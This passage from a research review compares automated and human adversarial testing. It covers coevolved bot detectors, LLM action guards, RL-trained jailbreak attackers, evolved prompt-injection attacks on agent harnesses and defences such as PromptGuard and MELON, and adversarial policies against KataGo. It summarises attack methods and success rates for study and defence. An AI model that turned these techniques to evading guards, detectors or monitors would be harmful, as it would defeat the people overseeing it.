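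| Detector's training | Imitation start | Engagement start | Evasion start | Worst after re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.41 → 0.78 | 0.28 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Coevolution with one agent | 0.33 → 0.64 | 0.24 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Ten agents, random order | 0.22 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.21 → 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Ten agents, easiest first | 0.15 → 0.23 | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.16 → 0.22 | 0.23 |

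All four detectors wrongly flagged 10 to 13 per cent of genuine accounts, so the low miss rates of the better ones did not come from flagging more people.

The top row also allows a comparison that Tian and Rizoiu do not draw, between coevolution and one-sided search against the same fixed detector. The detector trained on archived campaigns took no part in the contests, so the first number in each cell of that row comes from replaying the final attackers of a contest against it. Attackers trained directly on the detector evaded it nearly twice as often as the replayed ones, whichever start they had. The directly trained attackers from the evasion start needed only about 14 rounds of training to reach a miss rate of 0.5 on a validation set. The comparison is a little unfair to coevolution, because a tester would store attackers from throughout each contest and try them all, not only the final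 ones.

### Variety and co-adaptation

Coevolution with one agent reduced the detector's worst-case failure rate from 81 to 64 per cent, but the protection was narrow. Fresh attackers from the evasion start, the kind it had trained with, got past it 31 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those from the imitation start. Training on ten agents in random order made the detector slightly worse against the first kind, at 34 per cent, but much better against the second, at 37 per cent.

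Co-adaptation may have mattered as well as variety, since nine of the ten agents came out of contests with adapting detectors. The final detector trained on frozen copies of the agents, so nothing was adapting to it at that stage. Coevolution may have been a good way to produce varied attackers, but ten attackers trained separately against fixed detectors might have worked just as well, and comparing the four detectors doesn't test that possibility. The equal budgets also apply only to the renewed attacks. Both detectors trained on ten agents depended on ten completed contests, which took far more computing than the single contest that produced the 0.64 result.

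Both detectors trained on the same ten agents, so the improvement from 0.37 to 0.23 came from the order of the agents, not their variety. Tian and Rizoiu also tested detectors on campaigns by actors absent from the training data, using F1, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. They report an F1 of 0.81 for easiest first, 0.74 for random order and 0.67 for hardest first. The detector that had coevolved with a single agent also scored 0.67, so the extra agents brought no benefit on this test when the hardest came first. Cartlidge and Bullock's hosts likewise stopped improving when their parasites became too strong. Tian and Rizoiu did not re-attack the hardest-first detector, so its worst case is unknown.

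### How firm is 0.23?

The figure of 0.23 is probably a loose lower bound on the worst case. It is the highest of three averages, whereas a tester looking for weaknesses would keep the single most successful attacker from all fifteen runs. It also describes the attackers at the end of training, which may not be when they were most dangerous. Against the random-order detector, attackers from the imitation start exceeded a miss rate of 0.5 on the validation set after about 72 rounds, but their final miss rate on the test set was 0.37. The ranking of the detectors seems more reliable than the figures themselves, since no fresh attacker exceeded 0.5 against the full method.

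Attackers from the imitation start were penalized for behaving differently from the real campaigns. In the original contests, removing this penalty let such agents evade detection 5 to 8 percentage points more often, but their activity became less similar to that of the real accounts, with the similarity score falling from 0.71 to 0.42. The imitation start produced the highest miss rate against three of the four detectors, including the best one, so the penalty may have lowered the headline miss rates. Whether a tester should keep it depends on how closely the simulated attackers need to resemble human ones.

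The choice of reward mattered here, as it did with C*. Agents rewarded only for engagement became easier to catch because they picked up habits that had exposed real campaigns. A frozen detector's performance against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92 as they trained. A tester who used these agents as attackers would have mistaken a weak detector for an excellent one.

### What an updated archive adds

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that separates the effect of training on attacks from the effect of training on attacks that adapt. The defence is a guard, a language model that reads a written policy and decides whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action. A policy might let the agent transfer up to $500, so the guard has to check the details of each action as well as its type.

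In each of ten rounds, another language model used an archive of attack strategies to write requests meant to make the agent break a rule. The guard then trained on equal numbers of permitted and forbidden actions, including some it had misjudged, using supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. The attacking model's weights never changed, so it could adapt only through the archive. The main run added strategies that passed a trial to the archive, while the control kept the original 18. Both runs began with the same guard and had the same number of attempts and training steps.

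The guard can block an action or flag it for checking. The table gives results, in per cent, for 535 attacks and 535 harmless requests in settings similar to those used in training. The last two columns show what the results would be if every flag also blocked the action.

| Guard | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks that succeed if flags block | Harmless requests blocked if flags block |
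|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 14.6 |
| Fixed archive | 10.84 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Updated archive | 8.22 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 12.5 |

Training with the fixed archive accounts for 8.8 points of the 11.4-point fall, and updating the archive accounts for the other 2.6. In less familiar settings, the update reduced successful attacks from 14 to 12 out of 152, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

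The update mostly made the guard more likely to block attacks that it would otherwise only have flagged, so even the 2.6-point difference does not mean that it learned to recognise new attacks. The updated guard blocked 15 attacks that had succeeded against the other guard, but the other guard had flagged 13 of them. If flags also stop the action, the fixed archive does better by one attack.

This is weak evidence against adaptation in general, because the attacks adapted so little. The archive gained only seven strategies in ten rounds, and none before the fourth. Shang and colleagues also trained each guard only once, so their confidence interval for the difference, from 1.3 to 4.1 points, reflects the choice of test cases but not variation between training runs.

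No one ran new attacks against the finished guards, either. Shang and colleagues prepared the test attacks in advance and used the same ones for every guard, so the 8.2 per cent success rate is not comparable to Tian and Rizoiu's 0.23. Tian and Rizoiu's static detector missed at most 46 per cent of the attackers prepared elsewhere, but 81 per cent once an attacker had trained on it.

A guard can also appear effective when the model it protects is refusing the attacks itself. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform for contests between attackers and defences. In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal defence blocked nothing but still had a perfect record, because the target model refused every attack. Shang and colleagues' results do not have this problem, because their agent carried out a forbidden action in more than 98 per cent of the attacks when it had neither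 a guard nor a copy of the policy.

### Attacks on unseen defenders

An attacker trained against one frozen language model can also succeed against others, unlike the Core War specialists, which learned attacks that worked only on the defender they trained against. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used *AdvGRPO*, a reinforcement-learning method from Microsoft, to train language models to obtain harmful answers from a frozen GPT-4.1. The strongest attacker could send up to five messages and read each reply before writing the next. It succeeded on 90 to 91 per cent of test objectives against GPT-4.1 and on 82 to 93 per cent against three models from other developers that were not used in its training.

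One-sided search can therefore produce attacks that are stronger in both senses. Chat models probably share many weaknesses because their developers train them in similar ways, whereas Core War programs by different authors may have little in common. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that training against a relatively strong defender produced attacks that transferred better. The three unseen models were small and may simply have been weaker on a single scale, as in DIAGONAL.

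The attacker succeeds against a broad range of models partly because it can respond to their replies. A version limited to a single message succeeded 61 to 78 per cent of the time against the unseen models. Some of the remaining breadth may not come from training, since the same language model, untrained but given the same instructions, succeeded about 60 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1.

These attackers had not coevolved with anything. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained both sides together, they had to give the attacker a head start, because otherwise the defender dominated and the attacker had little to learn from. Against the resulting defender, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 18.8 to 4.7 per cent. On a collection of jailbreaks called Do-Anything-Now, it fell only from 39.3 to 24.0 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect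 that the defender had seen too little variety, since the attackers' methods had narrowed to a few ways of framing a request. They tried two techniques for keeping a model's word choices varied, but neither solved the problem. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead, which is similar to what MAP-Elites already does.

In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved both attacks and defences, using a language model to write the changes. The defences are harnesses, the programs that control what a language-model agent sees and which tools it can use. The researchers froze harnesses that had resisted the standard attacks and evolved new attacks against them. When they replayed the 82 successful attacks on four other harnesses, 43 worked on all four. The breadth of these attacks lies somewhere between that of the attacks in Core War and those on the chat models.

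Wang and colleagues then continued the search for better harnesses in two separate runs. Both started from the same point and had 128 new candidates, but only one used the evolved attacks. The runs found similar numbers of harnesses that still did their job (37 and 38), but the run with evolved attacks found substantially more that were very hard to attack.

### An arms race or a constant rate

A contest can look like an arms race even when neither side is changing. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its own experiments. Language-model attackers hide a known type of security flaw in a change to a program, and defenders review the change. In a small side study, the models' weights stayed frozen, and each side could adapt only by keeping written lessons from earlier rounds.

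Of the study's 36 rounds, 20 contained a real flaw, and the defender missed 9 of those 20, a rate of 0.45. In successive six-round windows, the miss rate was 0.50, 0.25, 0.75, 0.67, 0.50 and 0. These changes do not establish that the defender learned, the attacker then adapted and the defender finally won.

Pahwa and colleagues compared this account with a simpler one, in which the attacker succeeds 45 per cent of the time throughout. Each window contained only two to four flaws, and all six results fell within the range a constant rate would produce. At that rate, three attempts would all fail 17 per cent of the time (0.55^3), as they did in the final window. In blocks of twelve rounds, the success rates were 0.33, 0.71 and 0.29, and simulated attackers with a constant rate produced at least as large a spread in 28 per cent of runs.

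The check can miss adaptation because, with three attempts per window, the standard error is about 29 percentage points, so only a very large change would stand out. With a hundred attempts per window, it would be 5 points. The same check would suit other short contests, such as the coevolution runs that began with C*.

In their main experiment, Pahwa and colleagues trained populations of four attackers and four defenders and measured 100 attempts at each checkpoint. The attackers' success rate against the current defenders stayed close to 0.14 throughout. A rate can stay flat because both sides improve equally or because both have stalled, and more data alone would not have shown which had happened. Tests against frozen opponents showed that both sides had improved. Against the original defenders, the attackers' success rate rose from 0.19 to 0.37, and the defenders' accuracy against the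 original attackers rose from 62 to 89 per cent.

This experiment also supports the case for variety. The defenders were tested on four applications not used in training, where guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. A defender trained against a frozen attacker reached 60.8 per cent, and one trained with a single attacker, each adapting to the other, reached 61.4 per cent. The populations produced a defender with 64.8 per cent accuracy, which fell to 63.6 per cent when Pahwa and colleagues removed the rules that kept the members of each population different.

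Pahwa and colleagues combine the two kinds of search. Reinforcement learning trains every member, and every 50 rounds a mutated copy or a recombination of better members replaces the weakest. When they used plain copies instead, accuracy fell by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Mutation and recombination, the parts taken from genetic algorithms, thus contributed little here, and selection that favoured both success and variety contributed more.

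In a second version of the experiment, the attackers wrote jailbreaks and the defenders were guards. Pahwa and colleagues replayed the final attackers on WildGuard, a published guard that was not used in training. The attackers succeeded 27.8 per cent of the time, up from 12.4 per cent before coevolution. Their success rate was 9.3 per cent against the guard they had coevolved with and 18.6 per cent against a guard trained on a frozen attacker. Replaying coevolved attackers can therefore reveal weaknesses in a fixed policy they did not train against. Pahwa and colleagues did not compare these attackers with others trained directly on WildGuard, and direct training may achieve a much higher success rate. On Tian and Rizoiu's static detector, directly trained attackers succeeded nearly twice as often as replayed attackers.

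## Simulated attackers compared with human ones

Programs produced nearly all the attacks described so far. Few studies have let people and an automated search attack the same fixed policy, so there is little evidence on whether human attackers would find much the same weaknesses. Two cases come close, one in the board game Go and the other in defences for language models. Neither used a pure coevolutionary genetic algorithm. The Go attackers were trained by reinforcement learning. The main search against the language-model defences was a genetic algorithm in which only the attacks evolved, and a language model wrote the mutations.

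### A person learns from a program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time of these studies, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, and it plays better when it examines more positions before each move.

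In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained an attacker against it. (This is a different Wang from the one in the harness study.) The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so it first faced early versions from KataGo's training history, then later ones, then the latest version with more and more search. A series of weaker opponents would help in the same way on the DIAGONAL problem.

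The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after 20 days of computing on one V100 chip. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. Human players would normally have removed the attacker's hopeless stones before counting, and KataGo would have won. When the team barred KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

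The team then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This attacker beat the unpatched KataGo in 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took 2,223 chip-days, about 14 per cent of the computing they estimate was used to train KataGo.

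The attacker is "stronger" only in that it does more damage to this policy. It loses to amateurs, and it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other people have used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. People seem to have adapted the strategy to new opponents better than the trained attacker, which planned its moves as if every opponent were KataGo.

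This shows that a person can use what an automated search finds, but not that people would have found it themselves, since Pelrine learned it from the program. People had already noticed the underlying flaw, however. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer recalled that the misjudgement of ring-shaped groups first came to light in about 2020 or 2021, and that several other programs shared it. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it to win games before the search found a reliable way to do so.

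### New defences, new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups, and the original attacker gradually stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own by training new attackers against each. For one of their defences, they spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo. For the other, they built a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's usual design caused the blind spot.

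| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate (%) | Attacker's training cost (% of program's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 91 | 9 |
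| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

The first two rows show Wang and colleagues' results. They reported 14 per cent, which appears here as 10 per cent because Tseng and colleagues give a higher figure for the compute used to train KataGo. The transformer had trained so briefly that attacking it took more compute than training it.

Most of the new attackers used variations on the ring. The variations look much alike to an amateur and are easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often lost to another. The attacker that won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version used a new tactic, inducing KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repetition then stopped it from recapturing.

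The nine-round defence is the closest of these to coevolution. With a modest amount of search, its final version lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers from earlier rounds. It had trained against those attackers, and a test that only replayed them would have made it look safe. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers from outside the nine rounds against the final version. These won 81 and 91 per cent of games when the defence examined 512 positions per move, but both failed against deeper search, with the first winning only 4 per cent at 4,096 positions.

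The attacker that had been through all nine rounds, and finished by training on the final version, held up much better, winning 59 per cent at 4,096 positions and 42 per cent at 65,536. This is some evidence that an arms race followed by a direct search on P can find a more damaging attack than a direct search alone. This attacker used far more compute, 7,337 chip-days in total compared with 1,401 and 2,434 for the other two. But extra training for those two might not have closed the gap, because both had stopped improving.

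People could reproduce several of the new attacks, but not always against the program at full strength. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, includes a game in which Pelrine beat the program's December 2023 version playing without search. According to the site, the technique requires more precision as the program searches more, and is hard for people to learn. A trained attacker can therefore expose a weakness that few people could exploit by hand.

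Both studies' results may be out of date, since KataGo has kept training since May 2024 and there seems to be no published test of these attacks on a recent version. Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might give better protection. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of such methods in another two-player setting. The methods almost always made policies harder to exploit than ordinary single-player training did, but an attacker trained against each frozen policy still ended up winning more than half its games.

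KataGo has since lost to a person in a more conventional way. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against it and won the next two, the last by eleven and a half points, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points, and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). In the second game he chose an opening that settles a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He planned to protect his lead, not to lure KataGo into a blunder.

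### A search and a contest

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because people and the search tried independently to break the same defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

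Nasr and colleagues used a genetic algorithm against most of the prompt-injection defences. One language model rewrote promising attacks, another scored the results from 1 to 10, and MAP-Elites kept the attacks varied. Each search could query the defence up to 800 times. The researchers also tried a simpler evolutionary algorithm, and doubt that the choice between such algorithms matters much.

They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. The table shows the five defences for which they give detailed contest results. Each range runs from the most resistant language model to the least.

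| Defence | How it works | Ready-made attack (% of scenarios) | Search (% of scenarios) | Contest (% of submissions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 0–28 | 47–99 | 0.4–43.7 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 0–25 | 69–100 | 0.2–12.0 |
| Protect AI | Detects suspicious text | 0–31 | 81–94 | 0.0–32.5 |
| PromptGuard | Detects suspicious text | 0–35 | 75–99 | 1.0–23.8 |
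| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 0–23 | 71–95 | 0.0–2.4 |

The last two columns are not comparable. In the search column, a scenario counts as a success if any of the 800 queries succeeds, while the contest figures are success rates across all submissions, including those by beginners. The two columns also cover different sets of language models. The contest figures may depend as much on who took part as on the defence. With one model, 23.8 per cent of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and only 9.3 per cent without it, although a detector can hardly make attacks easier.

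For a fairer comparison, Nasr and colleagues used 29 scenarios that both the search and the contestants had attempted. In each one, at least one contestant succeeded. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69 per cent).

The contestants had an advantage in numbers, though. Up to about 500 people worked on each scenario, whereas the search had one run. If 300 people made 50 attempts each, they would make 15,000 attempts, compared with the search's 800. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped the search a lot, because its results varied widely from run to run. If every run had a 69 per cent chance of breaking each scenario, three independent runs would break 97 per cent of them. The nine scenarios that the search did not break were probably harder than the rest, so the true gain would probably be smaller.

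Individual contestants were not clearly better than the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. However, contestants did not know whether a defence was in place, whereas the search received confidence scores from the detectors.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that surviving an automated attack is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a robust defence. They recommend that companies also let people attack their systems, and give those people full details of the defences. They limit their claim that humans have the advantage to the time of writing, October 2025. A newer language model might write better mutations, though the models under attack have changed too.

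Even if people and the search had succeeded equally often, they might have found different weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues do not compare the content of the two sets of attacks. They report only that, at a glance, the search used no strategy completely new to the literature or the internet. This suggests that the search mostly reworked ideas people had already published, as one might expect when a language model writes the mutations.

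People can also notice a kind of variation that a standard test leaves out. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, rewrote 48 standard prompt-injection attacks by hand, changing how each was delivered but not its goal. The number that succeeded rose from 3 to 10 against a defence called Meta-SecAlign, from 7 to 16 against PIGuard and from 4 to 26 against TSGuard. Yang and colleagues then added the property that had made their rewrites effective to the score of an automated search, which produced more examples. This reverses the order in Go, where people copied an idea that came from the search.

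### How real attackers differ

A real attacker can do things that nobody put in the model. STEALTH's grammar had no bonds or options, and a search limited to written constitutions could not have produced the 20-line program that defeated C*. *Position* (2025), on defences for machine-learning systems, makes the general point that an attacker needs only one route that the defence does not cover. The problem applies even to Go, whose rules define every legal move, because Shin's handicap and KataGo's 20-second limit were also part of the contest. The studies of trained attackers do not report tests under such conditions.

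Real attackers also have goals and constraints that the fitness score leaves out. Even Nasr and colleagues' contestants were not quite trying to do damage, because they lost points for long attacks and the shortest successful one in each challenge earned $200. A criminal may prefer a modest but safe profit to doing the most damage. Hundreds of failed queries use only computing time in a simulation, but they might get a real attacker caught. Discovering the ring strategy took the equivalent of six years on one chip, more computing time than most people would use to win at Go, but once the games were public, anyone could study them for free.

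A simulated attacker may have more information than a human one, or less. Wang and colleagues' attacker could consult KataGo's own network while planning its moves, which an opponent on a public server normally cannot do. But a human attacker might have read a description of the defence or once worked for the company that built it, and a simulated one may lack that knowledge. Nasr and colleagues measured the difference such knowledge can make. With one language model, their search succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95 per cent of the time with it.

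Publishing a test can change what attackers do. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, an online discussion among Go players, members pieced together the ring strategy from the published games. One posted a short recipe but pointed out that getting KataGo to build the ring was a separate problem. Another got KataGo to abandon a large group but still lost the game. A member later reported a win, although against a bot that searched very little. A forecast based on how people played before the study would not have predicted these attempts.

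Defenders react as well. Tony Wang, the first author of the original Go study, notes that Go programs used to share other well-known weaknesses, including one in a complicated opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. Developers have since added countermeasures, and these weaknesses no longer reliably win games against top programs. (Shin chose the same opening in his second game, but for its effect on the space left on the board.)

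An automated test can partly reproduce how attackers react to a changed defence by running again after each change. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a prompt-injection test in which, if a developer trains a detector on the attacks found, the tester repeats the search against the new detector. The defences that did best in that study restricted where an agent could get the details of its actions, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

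### Finding a weakness without predicting an attacker

Despite all these differences, a stress test can still be useful, because it does not have to predict anyone's behaviour. KataGo misjudged ring-shaped groups whether or not a person would ever have discovered how to exploit this, and its developer could start to repair the problem without knowing who might use it or when. *AutoDojo* relies on the same reasoning when it treats a single success as enough to show that an attacker can defeat a defence.

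The reply holds only if the weakness is real. The passing trick worked only because of the scoring rules, and a commenter in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* thought the harsh reception of the first version of the Go study was mostly deserved. The ring strategy succeeded in a much better test, in which Pelrine used it under ordinary playing conditions against a bot the team did not control. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand because the models that usually judge such attacks can also be fooled.

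Even a real weakness may be only one example of a larger problem. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to protect KataGo against any one attack, but new versions of the ring attack kept working. After a repair, the owner of a policy should therefore run a new search instead of only replaying the old attack.

Some decisions do require a prediction. An owner who has found five weaknesses but can fix only one needs to know which ones attackers are likely to use, and neither case provides that information. The reply also doesn't help when a search finds nothing, as in the nine language-model scenarios that only people broke.
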